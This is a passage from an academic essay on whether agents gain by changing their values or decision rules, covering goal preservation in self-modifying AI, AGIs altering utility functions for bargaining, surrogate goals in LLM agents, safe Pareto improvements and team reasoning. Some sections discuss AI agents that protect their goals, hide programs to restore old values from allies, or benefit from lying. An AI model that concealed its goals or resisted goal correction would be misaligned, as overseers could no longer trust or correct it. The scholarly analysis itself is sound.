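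Many cases fall between the two extremes. Suppose that the rival finds out about the bonus with probability *v*, and that the manager knows whether it has. A bonus of 3 then pays if 18*v* + 13.75(1 − *v*) is more than 16, which requires *v* above about 0.53. Gauthier's constrained maximisers similarly need others to recognise them often enough. Smaller bonuses pay at lower values of *v*. With a bonus of *s*, the owner gains (12*s* − 2*s*²)/9 if the rival sees it and loses *s*²/4 otherwise. When *s* is small, the loss is tiny compared with the gain, so a bonus of 0.3 is just worth having even if the rival notices only one time in ten. A slight change of values can therefore be useful even if others rarely detect it.

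### Why an agent would normally keep its goals

People can change their values only slowly and unreliably, but a computer program might be able to rewrite its own. Most writers expect that it usually would not do so. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals (his term for terminal values) if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them, whatever they are. Hibbard (2011) proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* for agents that change themselves only when they expect a definite improvement.

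In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened the result and showed what it depends on. They imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. Whether the program does this depends on how it evaluates the future.

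A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it makes the change at once and has no further reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but does not realise that the change would affect its later moves. It is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how it would play afterwards. It leaves its goal alone because it would otherwise win fewer games. If *u* is its present utility function and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the histories after each step, it scores a possible change by

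E[*u*(*h*₁) + γ*u*(*h*₂) + γ²*u*(*h*₃) + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less, and whatever policy the agent would then have chooses the later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy the realistic agent might adopt does as well, by its original utility function, as the policy it started with. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to save computing time.

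The proof assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if nothing outside the agent can access its internals. But it excludes the case of the stranded traveller, whose driver can read him. If the driver stops with the same probability *s* whatever the traveller is like, a traveller who would refuse to pay can expect 1,000,000*s*, and one who has come to care about paying can expect 999,000*s*, so he should stay as he is. If the driver can read him, the change raises his chance of rescue from 1% to 99%, and a realistic agent would make it. The theorem therefore does not conflict with MacIntosh's argument, because it applies to agents whose goals nobody else can see.

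Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. Storing part of a complicated goal may take more resources than that part is worth. The agent may also have a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. In "social signaling", other agents infer the agent's behaviour from its goals, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let them verify this. In "social preferences", others care what the agent's goals are, and it changes its goals to please or frustrate them.

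These last two exceptions look similar, but the question about the enemy has a different answer in each. The desert driver cares about signals, since a bond would satisfy him just as well as gratitude would. The graduate school that admits only students who love their subject cares what its students want, and would not accept a student who had only resolved to behave exactly like someone who loved it.

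### Why not keep the goals and change the behaviour?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about goal preservation before Bostrom, also made an exception for bargaining. He suggested that an agent might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and then reveal it to an opponent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop this idea for an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine whose intellectual abilities are as broad as a person's. They think that it would usually want to change its utility function only under three conditions:

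1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They then raise a riddle about the first condition. Let π be the best behaviour according to the old utility function *U*, and π′ the best according to the new one, *U*′. If the change is worthwhile, π′ must do better than π according to *U*. But π was supposed to be the best according to *U*. So why doesn't the agent switch to π′ and keep *U*?

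Miller and colleagues answer that changing *U* can itself be part of the best behaviour. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that displays utility functions. He will shoot the agent, and destroy everything that has value under *U*, unless the agent adopts *U*′. No agent can satisfy him while keeping *U*, however it behaves. The example removes the apparent contradiction, but this villain cares about the agent's goals themselves. It is much less clear that the answer works when others only want to predict what the agent will do.

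In Miller and colleagues' example of a promise, an AGI that offers Alice a reward for treating it nicely is in the same position as the stranded traveller. They recommend a visible change that makes breaking its word very unpleasant for the AGI. But Alice wants the reward and doesn't care how the AGI would feel about withholding it. An AGI that kept *U* and would reliably pay would be just as good for her.

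The riddle therefore arises again for promises, unless an agent that keeps *U* must choose whatever serves *U* best at each moment. MacIntosh thinks a rational agent must. Gauthier and the defenders of functional decision theory think it can keep *U* and still pay. Miller and colleagues say the debate over decision theories probably matters for cases like blackmail, but choose not to pursue it.

Several of the other examples also depend only on predicted behaviour. In one, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent who would hate to receive less than $80 will probably be offered $80, but so will an agent with a known policy of refusing anything less. If both agents demand $80, both get nothing, whether the demands come from what they want or from their policies.

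One example does seem to require a real change of values. A machine that wants paperclips expects to meet hostile agents. It makes itself hate *green* paperclips, so the hostile agents make them to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips. Pretending to hate them would not work if the agents could see the pretence, because they want the machine to suffer, not to act in a particular way. Similarly, friends who want to be loved do not get what they want from someone who only follows a policy of treating them lovingly.

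Changing values to win trust can also go wrong in a way that changing a policy need not. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by changing their values so that each cares equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Accepting is worthwhile by their mixed values, since the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips, even though each change looked sensible when it was made.

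The machine could have protected itself by adding a clause at the first change that forbade any later change that would be bad for paperclips. But an ally who learns of the clause will wonder what else the machine has hidden, perhaps even a program that will restore its old values once the alliance has served its purpose. Miller and colleagues expect machines to devote considerable resources to proving that they have no such program, and to searching themselves for one, since a machine with new values does not want its old ones back.

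Being readable is not always an advantage either. In another of their examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that it is weak will destroy it, and one who cannot tell will only raid the fields. If the AGI has made itself unable to lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that it is weak. Suppose a raid costs the AGI 10 and destruction costs it 100. A known liar then loses 10 every time, while an agent that cannot lie loses nothing when the castle is strong and 100 when it is weak, an average of 50.

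### Showing the whole policy

If others care only about what an agent will do, the agent could show them its policy directly. Game theorists study this as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the standard solution to the prisoner's dilemma in this setting, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

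With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Each would still rather exploit the other for 5. They reach an agreement without caring about each other, keeping promises, or cooperation.

The two firms could use the same method by each submitting the program "make 3 if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise make 4". Both then earn 18, and a firm that submitted something else would earn at most 16. With sales-loving managers, each firm earns only 11.52. The comparison is slightly unfair because the managers' preference for sales is unconditional, and preferences can be conditional too, like the ones MacIntosh designed for the prisoner's dilemma. But it shows that the firms can earn more without wanting anything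 except profit.

Whether the program is a new decision rule depends on who the agent is. If a person submits it and cannot take it back, he has bound himself, as Kavka's defender does when he hands retaliation to a machine. If the agent *is* the program, there is no one else who might want to interfere with it. Its code may include a utility function that ranks 5 above 3, but that function does not make it defect against its twin.

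One difficulty with program equilibrium is that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against one that differs by a comma. Another is that there are many equilibria, including one in which both programs always defect. In a bargaining game, each player will favour an equilibrium that gives him the larger share, and reading each other's code does not settle which of them should give way.

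### Giving threats a harmless target

A more recent proposal adds a new goal to an agent to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, credit the idea to Tobias Baumann, who proposed it in 2017. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him, and Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Before she does, Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, which makes it mind her burning $100 exactly as much as her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

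Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob 50, the advertisements would cost him 200, and his agent gives in to threats four times out of five. An ordinary threat then costs him 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80 on average, and a threat to burn money costs him 0.8 × 50 = 40. Alice does equally well either way, so she has no reason to resist the arrangement, though she would if Bob committed to ignoring all threats. But she also doesn't have much reason to choose the threat to burn money. Bob can give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to ordinary threats.

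Alice has to believe that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues try to produce something much narrower in language models than the change in wants that the word "goal" suggests. They do not want the agent to prevent people from burning money in general, and they test whether it does. Bob needs an agent that minds burnt money only when someone is threatening him, whereas one that minded it for its own sake would try to prevent it whenever it could.

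They compare four methods. One describes the surrogate goal in the instructions given to the model. Another trains the model to respond alike to threats to burn money and to the ordinary threats they replace. A third splits the task into three steps, each with a fresh prompt. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money, then translates any such threat into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation without seeing the original. The fourth adds special training for the translation step.

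In tests on 101 scenarios, training and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both worked much better than simple instructions. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now far behind newer models, so the ranking may not hold for current systems.

The three-step method is the most instructive for the question about values because nothing in the system cares about burnt money at any stage. The prompt that produces the decision contains only an ordinary threat, and the result is what Bob wanted. Oesterheld and colleagues keep the steps separate partly because a model might be less likely to give in if it were told that the threat was harmless to its user. MacIntosh's defender has the same problem if some of his old aversion to harm survives and he remembers it at the wrong moment. Bob solves this problem by controlling what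 the agent knows, without changing what it wants.

### Improving a bargain without predicting it

Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the bargaining would have gone, so the parties need not agree about who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two countries that both want a stretch of desert with oil under it. Each country has a representative decide whether to send an army and whether to demand the desert. Sending an army is always better than not sending one, so by default both representatives do, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war. The countries can instead agree to tell their representatives to send no army and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war.

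| | Both demand | One demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3 each | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Without armies, as the countries see it | 1 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| Without armies, as the representatives see it | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |

The first and last rows are the same, so the representatives should bargain as they would have with armies. Whoever would have got the desert still gets it, but a diplomatic dispute replaces any war. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the arrangement raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The representatives need their artificial horror of a clash. If they felt as their countries do, both would demand the desert every time, and a country that expected to win it outright would refuse to sign.

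Here, changing the representatives' utility functions achieves what honest instructions could not, while the countries still want what they wanted before. Later work avoids even this change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that to make new utility functions credible, a country would have to show how its representative reaches decisions, which seems impossible when the decisions happen in people's heads. They look instead for promises that others can check afterwards by seeing what people did.

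In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries claim a disputed seaway. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, they get 5 and 0 respectively. If both make announcements, they get 2 each, and if both send navies, they get −10 each. The countries agree to write down their choices, which then determine what they actually do according to agreed rules. The resulting actions can include ones that neither country would risk by itself, such as claiming the other's waters too. With a lottery over these actions, they can turn every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. A country that alone chooses to send its navy still gets 5, but the other now gets 2 instead of 0, and if both choose announcements, they get 3.2 each. If both choose navies, they should get −4 each, which an even chance of war and joint control provides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5, which does not fit their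 formula.

Since the new payoffs preserve the structure of the old ones, each country should write down whatever it would otherwise have done. No country has to acquire a new goal, real or artificial. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between players. In one game, a player who would have won 5 while the other got 1 can instead accept an outcome worth 8 to him and 0 to the other, then pay the other 3. He still ends up with 5, and the other gets 3 instead of 1. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more common, and larger, than earlier methods did.

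Programs that can read each other can also reach better bargaining outcomes without changing their utility functions. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe programs that "renegotiate". Each bargains as it otherwise would, and if the result would be bad for both, they move together to one that is better for both.

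These arrangements weaken the case that a bargaining advantage requires different values, but they all need a way to stop the parties from backing out. A country that loses on paper would want to ignore the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld rely on courts or reputation to prevent this, so their players bind themselves as Schelling's house buyer does. The other proposals need an agent whose workings outsiders can inspect. The driver in the desert has no court to rely on and no copy of the traveller's program. If he can tell from a stranger's face only whether the man cares about people who help him, then coming to care may be the only change that gets the traveller home, even though the driver is interested only in the fare.

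## Acting for a group: changed payoffs or a changed way of reasoning

If two players in a prisoner's dilemma care enough about each other, they will cooperate without courts, bonds or readable programs. Each counts the other's payoff alongside her own and chooses the action that scores best. Economists call this a payoff transformation, and it changes the player's utility function.

A player can also ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". She works out which pair of actions would be best for the two of them and then does her part. The economist Michael Bacharach called this an agency transformation. It changes her decision rule, because she no longer compares her own actions based on what she expects her partner to do.

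The first kind of player fits easily into standard decision theory. As Gold and Sugden point out in *Theories of Team Agency*, a person may be altruistic or dislike inequality, but these are still her own preferences, and she still chooses what she most prefers. The idea that a team could choose is harder to fit into the theory.

### Caring about the other player's payoff

Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that a player values each outcome at

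her own payoff + *a* × her partner's payoff.

Against a cooperator, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 (from 5 to 3) and raises her partner's by 3, so it is worthwhile once *a* reaches 2/3. Against a defector, it lowers her payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile once *a* reaches 1/4. The table shows how she values the four outcomes at three values of *a*.

| Weight *a* | Both cooperate | Only she defects | Only she cooperates | Both defect |
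|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With a weight below 1/4 she always defects, and with a weight above 2/3 she always cooperates. Between those values, the game becomes Chicken. At a weight of 1/2, for example, each player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. The game then has two stable outcomes without randomizing, and in each, one player exploits the other. The players could also each cooperate with probability 2/3. Their own payoffs would then average about 2.56, more than the 1 that selfish players get but less than the 3 they would get if both always cooperated.

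Moderate concern is also risky if the partner doesn't share it. A selfish partner who knows that her weight is 1/2 will defect, because he can count on her to cooperate anyway. She ends up with 0, whereas a player known to be selfish would have got 1.

The middle range depends on the payoffs. In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), MacIntosh uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A player who cooperates then lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2, whatever the partner does, so both thresholds are 1/2 and Chicken never arises.

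### Choosing as if one had other preferences

In a 1974 essay, Amartya Sen suggested that a moral person would rank the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in one of two other ways.

| Ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only she defects | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only she cooperates |
| Assurance game | Both cooperate | Only she defects | Both defect | Only she cooperates |
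| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only she cooperates | Only she defects | Both defect |

A player with the assurance ranking cooperates if she is sure that her partner will, while one with the other-regarding ranking cooperates whatever her partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no weight on the partner's payoff can produce the assurance ranking, because the weight would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4. The other-regarding ranking requires a weight between 1 and 1.5, so a player with that ranking cares more about her partner's payoff than about her own.

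Sen proposed that people need not have these preferences. If both players only act as if they had them, each gets 3 instead of 1, and so does better by her real preferences. He concluded that people should bring each other up to have moral preferences or to act as if they did. He also suggested thinking of morality as a ranking of rankings, so that a moral person is one who would rather act on some of her possible preferences than on others.

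MacIntosh asks whether one person, acting alone, would have reason to follow this advice. Adopting the other-regarding ranking would not serve her old preferences. If her partner has not changed, he can exploit her, and if he has, she would do better to stay as she was and exploit him. She could instead keep her old preferences and dispose herself to act as if she had the new ones, but only with people who are similarly disposed. MacIntosh thinks this fails for the same reason as Gauthier's constrained maximisation.

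She might try to avoid this by adding to her old preferences a strong preference for choosing as an other-regarding person would. But then joint cooperation comes first in her combined list as a way of choosing and sixth as an outcome, so MacIntosh thinks she is conflicted rather than moral. A possible answer comes from Sen, who distinguishes the order in which outcomes would be good for a person from the order in which she chooses them. These orders can differ without contradiction, and they conflict only if both are supposed to record what she wants all things considered.

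MacIntosh admits it is unclear whether Sen thinks it rational for people to change unilaterally. Sen may have meant only that we should encourage each other to change, in which case it matters less that nobody would want to go first.

The assurance ranking does better than the other-regarding one when the players can see each other's choices, because each can get the other to cooperate by cooperating herself. But MacIntosh's example with values of 40, 30, 20 and 10 uses the same assurance ranking, and there a player who chooses in secret may still have no reason to cooperate.

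### Two ways to match

In the assurance game, a cautious player has some justification for defecting, because cooperating alone is her worst outcome. That justification is absent in Hi-Lo, where two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. They get 10 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ.

Natalie Gold, a philosopher who works on team reasoning, notes that standard game theory cannot recommend that both players choose high, although that seems the obvious choice. Under that theory, each player should make the best reply to what she expects of the other. The best reply is to match the other's choice, so both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria. If a player thinks there is more than a 1/11 chance that her partner will choose high, that is enough reason for her to choose it too. But her partner's choice depends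 on what he expects of her, and if each confidently expected the other to choose low, both expectations would be correct.

Caring about each other makes no difference. If each player gives the other's payoff a weight of *a*, the value of every outcome is multiplied by 1 + *a*. If *a* is 1, the matching outcomes are worth 20 and 2 instead of 10 and 1, and both are still equilibria. A dislike of inequality does not help either, because the players always get the same amount. Donald Regan made a similar point about utilitarians in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his example, two people can produce 10 units of good if both push a button, 6 if neither does, and none if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the most good she could given what the other did, but together they produce 4 units less than they could have.

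The question "what should we do?" has only one answer in Hi-Lo. A player who asks it compares the four pairs of choices, sees that "both choose high" is best for the two players together, and chooses high because that is her part. She doesn't need to predict her partner's choice first. This is called team reasoning, and Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden developed the theory separately.

Functional decision theory can give the same advice for a different reason. If an agent who follows it is sure that her partner uses the same decision procedure, she compares a payoff of 10 if the procedure produces "high" with a payoff of 1 if it produces "low". Team reasoners do not have to be copies of each other, as long as both treat the choice as a problem for the pair.

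Bacharach took Hi-Lo to show that identifying with a group changes how a person reasons as well as what she wants. People choose high, this seems rational, and no plausible change in how much they care about each other explains why. He thought both changes could happen together, and in the prisoner's dilemma a team reasoner needs both. If she asked "what should we do?" but ranked the pairs of actions by her own payoff, she would conclude that her partner should cooperate and she should defect. She has to rank the pairs by how good they are for the group.

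MacIntosh could accept team reasoning in Hi-Lo without giving up his view that rational agents maximise on their present preferences, because a player who does her part also does best for herself if her partner does his. He would object to it in the prisoner's dilemma, as he objects to Gauthier, because doing her part there lowers the player's own payoff by 2.

### When to reason as a team

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when a person should reason this way. Bacharach holds that a person does not choose whether she sees a situation as a problem for "us". It is a psychological fact about her, and features of the situation, such as a shared interest, can lead her to see it that way. Once she does, she should follow the plan that is best for the group, allowing for the chance that some members will not see the situation as she does.

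Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma takes the group's view with probability ω and otherwise defects. If the group's aim is the largest total payoff, a plan to cooperate whenever one takes the group's view produces on average

6ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)² = 2 + 6ω − 2ω²,

while a plan to defect produces 2. The plan to cooperate is better however small ω is, because even a lone cooperator raises the total from 2 to 5, all of which goes to the person exploiting her.

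The result changes if the group judges each outcome by how its worse-off member does. Cooperating then produces 3ω² + (1 − ω)² and defecting produces 1, so she should cooperate only if ω is above 1/2. The result therefore depends on what the group is supposed to want, which the theory of team reasoning does not settle by itself.

Sugden's team reasoner is more guarded and does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others will do theirs. Sugden illustrates team reasoning with two footballers, one of whom can pass left or right while the other decides which way to run. If both choose left, the chance of a goal is 10%; if both choose right, it is 11%; otherwise it is zero. Both should choose right, but a player who doubted that his teammate thought this way would have no particular reason to.

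This condition protects people from exploitation, but if each player waits for assurance that the other reasons as a team member, they can both wait forever, and each will be right that the other has not joined. The players again face a choice between two equilibria, this time in how they reason. Bacharach avoids this problem by denying that people choose how to see the game. But then something has caused the player to ask what the team should do without giving her a reason to, and she may wonder why she should keep asking when it will leave her worse off.

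### Whether changed payoffs can imitate team reasoning

Hugo Duijf argued in 2021 that a suitable change of payoffs can reproduce the choices of team reasoners. The change has to concern the player's own participation, not only how much each person receives. Suppose a player in Hi-Lo assigns a value of 2 to doing her part in the best joint plan. Choosing high is then worth 12 if her partner also chooses high and 2 if he doesn't, while choosing low is worth 0 or 1, so high is better whatever he does.

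Colman (2022), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that nobody doubted such a transformation was possible. In his view, the construction imitates team reasoning but leaves out its essential feature, the change in who is choosing. He adds that the transformation makes no sense when the payoffs already represent the players' utilities, because 10, 1 and 0 then include everything a player cares about.

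Like the traveller's penalty for breaking his own worthwhile plans, the bonus is a rule written as a utility function. A player also seems unable to know which action earns the bonus without first working out the best joint plan, which is the team's reasoning. But Colman's reply does not rule out that a person could come to value participation for its own sake. People do join in because they like joining in, and the bonus may describe them correctly.

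A simpler objection is that players choose high because they think their partner might choose either option. Against a partner who picks at random, high yields 5 on average and low yields 0.5, so ordinary self-interest is enough to explain the choice. This explanation seems quite natural to self-interested players, but it requires each of them to think that the other is not reasoning at all.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by penalizing players who choose high alone. If a lone high chooser loses 12, choosing high against a random partner is worth −1 on average, while choosing low is still worth 0.5. Someone replying to a random partner will choose low, but a team reasoner who trusts her partner will still choose high. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) used coordination games with similar losses, and its results fitted team reasoning better than replies to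 a random partner.

### Commitment and one's own goals

Sen moved from acting "as if" to a stronger claim in *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing that somebody is being tortured makes you feel ill, you have sympathy, and helping the victim will make you feel better. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you have a commitment. Sympathy can be modeled as a weight on the other person's payoff, but a committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for herself.

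That still allows her to be pursuing a goal of her own, such as ending torture. In the 1980s Sen argued that commitment can also break the link between a person's choices and her goals. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, observes that Sen's description of such choices is strikingly similar to his earlier account of acting on an "as if" ranking. In both accounts, the players do better by their true preferences because each follows a moral rule instead of pursuing her own goals.

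*Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (Sen 2005) defends the same position. Sen writes that a person can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond her own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. In his view, living among other people gives her reasons to take account of their goals too. In one of his examples, a passenger is enjoying the sun in a window seat when his neighbour, who wants to see his computer game better, asks him to lower the blind. The passenger thinks the game is silly and has no wish to help anyone play it, but he lowers the blind.

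The philosopher Philip Pettit replied that there are two ways to understand this. The neighbour's request may lead the passenger to form a new goal, such as letting the man do as he likes, which Pettit accepts. Or the passenger may act on his neighbour's goal without making it his own in any sense. Pettit finds this mysterious, because doing something intentionally seems to involve having some aim in doing it. On Pettit's reading, commitment changes a person's goals.

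Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that preferences are more than a record of choices and that economists lose something by treating every motive alike. But he would keep a single notion of preference and study the different factors that determine it. On this view, the passenger who lowers the blind prefers, on balance, to lower it, partly because of his regard for his neighbour.

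Hausman's proposal would remove the conflict that MacIntosh finds in Sen's moral agent, because her private interest and her moral rule would both contribute to one final ranking. But if we call that ranking her preference, we can no longer describe her as someone who prefers 5 to 3 and nonetheless cooperates, which is the possibility Sen wanted to explain.

One defence of Sen in the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) uses the idea of a group. On this view, nobody can pursue another individual's goal without making it her own, but some goals are shared, and a shared goal is not a collection of individual ones. A committed person therefore acts as a member of a team, on a goal that is *ours* but need not be *hers* in the sense that Pettit requires. This account fits the prisoner's dilemma and Hi-Lo quite well. It fits the passenger's case less well, because the passenger does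 not seem to share any goal with the man playing the silly game, unless both are trying to get along while sitting next to each other.

### Acting as a private person or as a member

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela drew a similar distinction between two ways of acting for a group. Someone can promote the group's interests as a private person, which he called the pro-group I-mode, or act as a member of the group, which he called the we-mode.

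A villager mends a footpath that everyone uses. In the pro-group I-mode, she does it because she herself wants the village to have a good path, and she can stop if she loses interest. In the we-mode, she does it because mending the path is the village's project. Tuomela gives three marks of the we-mode: her reason for acting comes from the group, the group's aim is achieved for one member only if it is achieved for all, and the members are committed to it together. Because the commitment is shared, she cannot release herself just by changing her mind, and the others may fairly complain if she stops.

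The private benefactor need not be selfish, and she may well do more for the village than a half-hearted member. Acting as a member also does not require a lasting attachment to the group, since strangers pushing a car out of the snow can act as members of a group for five minutes.

Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, use the Hi-Lo game to argue that the we-mode cannot be reduced to private concern for the group. If two players each privately want the group to get the payoff of 20, each must still choose based on what the other may do, so both choosing Hi and both choosing Lo remain equilibria. Players in the we-mode instead select the best outcome for the group and act accordingly.

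The argument works only if being in the we-mode includes asking the team's question, and Tuomela's three marks do not obviously guarantee that. The Hi-Lo players could accept 20 as the group's aim, succeed or fail together, and be answerable to each other for trying, yet still each not know what the other would choose. They resolve that difficulty by asking the team's question. The marks may make them more likely to reason this way, and they help explain why a member who doesn't do her part has let somebody down.

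### What group members know about each other

The theories predict different behavior when two people belong to the same group but only one of them knows it. If membership makes a person give more weight to other members' payoffs, her own knowledge that she is a member should be enough for her to act for the group. If she needs assurance that her partner is also thinking as a member, as Sugden holds, both must know, and each must know that the other does.

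Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013), in *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which players could choose among several levels of cooperation. They created groups in the laboratory by three methods, and varied whether shared membership was common knowledge or knowledge of it was asymmetric. One method failed to create any sense of group identity. With the other two, membership consistently increased cooperation when it was common knowledge, but its effect was unsystematic when knowledge was asymmetric.

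This is awkward for the view that members just care more about each other. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who puts a weight above 2/3 on her partner's payoff cooperates whatever she expects her partner to do. A player with a weight of 1/2 cooperates only if she thinks her partner's chance of cooperating is below 2/3. If common knowledge raised her estimate of that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, she would switch from cooperating to defecting, which is the opposite of the pattern Guala and colleagues found.

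Sugden's version of team reasoning predicts the pattern, but so do some conditional preferences, such as those MacIntosh designed, which lead people to cooperate only with partners they know to be of the same kind. The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that people give their partner's payoff a fixed weight, but it doesn't show whether they are reasoning as a team or care about their partner only if the partner cares too.

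Other evidence supports the preference explanation. In *The rationale of in-group favoritism*, Ciccarone, Di Bartolomeo and Papa consider why Bob might treat Ann better because she belongs to his group. He might have a basic preference for members, or he might expect Ann to count on better treatment from a fellow member and dislike disappointing her, the motive that Vanberg tried to separate from promise-keeping. Ciccarone and colleagues explain that the test is again to let only one of them know that they share a group. If Ann does not know, she has no special hopes for Bob to disappoint, so only a basic preference would lead him to favour her. The researchers found that changes in expectations could not account for the favouritism, and concluded that preferences were the most powerful explanation.

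The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they look because they concern different expectations. Ciccarone and colleagues ask whether Bob worries about what Ann hopes for. A player in a prisoner's dilemma also has to guess what her partner will *do*. Guala and colleagues note that group membership increases gifts in dictator games too. Like the dictators in Vanberg's experiment, these players have nobody to coordinate with, so greater concern for fellow members is enough to explain their generosity. Supposing that they also ask "what should we do?" adds very little to that explanation.

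## When valuing a group as a means becomes valuing it as an end

People who favour fellow members of a group may care about them for their own sake or only for what the group provides. These motives are hardest to tell apart when a group accepts only people it expects to be loyal, because anyone who wants the benefits then has a reason to become loyal.

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, describe savings clubs in which every member pays a fixed sum at each meeting and one member takes the whole pool, until everyone has had a turn. Suppose ten people each pay 100 a month. The woman who goes first gets 1,000 after paying only 100. She still owes 900 and will get nothing more from this round, so the others will let her go first only if they expect her to keep paying.

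A group member might keep contributing because the others would be furious if she stopped. Fessler and Quintelier call this objective commitment, since the penalties for backing out come from outside her. In subjective commitment, she values what she is doing in itself, and the only penalty for backing out would be her own bad feelings. Either kind can be enough on its own. Some terrorist organisations kill members who leave, so they have less need for members to be devoted.

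### What loyal conduct shows

If the woman keeps paying after her turn, she is not in the club only for what she can still get out of this round. But the club needs everyone to keep paying, so anybody who had made a sound commitment would do the same. *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse* follows the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun in defining a commitment as an intention to follow through even where it would otherwise be rational to reconsider. On that definition, a committed person would stay when the benefits stop.

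Releasing her from the commitment would be more revealing. Suppose the other members could still use the 900 but sincerely tell her that she need not pay it. Her commitment lapses, but they need the money as much as before. If she pays anyway, she probably cares about them, although she may just hate being in anyone's debt.

Now suppose that another club offers her a bonus of 50 a round to join. If she refuses in the middle of a round, that shows only that she honours her debts. Between rounds she owes nothing, so refusing is stronger evidence that she values her club for its own sake. But her club may give early turns only to people who will stay for years, in which case she may refuse because she committed herself to staying. Accepting the offer wouldn't prove that she values her club only as a means, since she could value it for its own sake but at less than 50 a round. She may also value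 something that both clubs provide, such as company, just as someone who loves singing for its own sake may move to a better choir.

A refusal does not show what she values about the club, either. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* explains that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks love is a disinterested concern for how the loved person fares, and that loving someone in the hope of gain is not real love. The equivalent for a club is wanting it to do well, which is different from wanting to belong to it. Suppose she becomes so forgetful about payments that the club would be better off without her. She will leave if she wants it to flourish, but stay if she wants above all to be a member. Both desires can be terminal values, but the desire to be a member is indexical, meaning that it refers to the agent herself.

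Concern for reputation can't explain a sacrifice that nobody sees. If the treasurer overpays a member by 100 and nobody will ever find out, she gains no credit by secretly returning the money. But people who can read character will not trust someone who is honest only when watched, so to win their trust, her commitment has to cover what she does in private as well.

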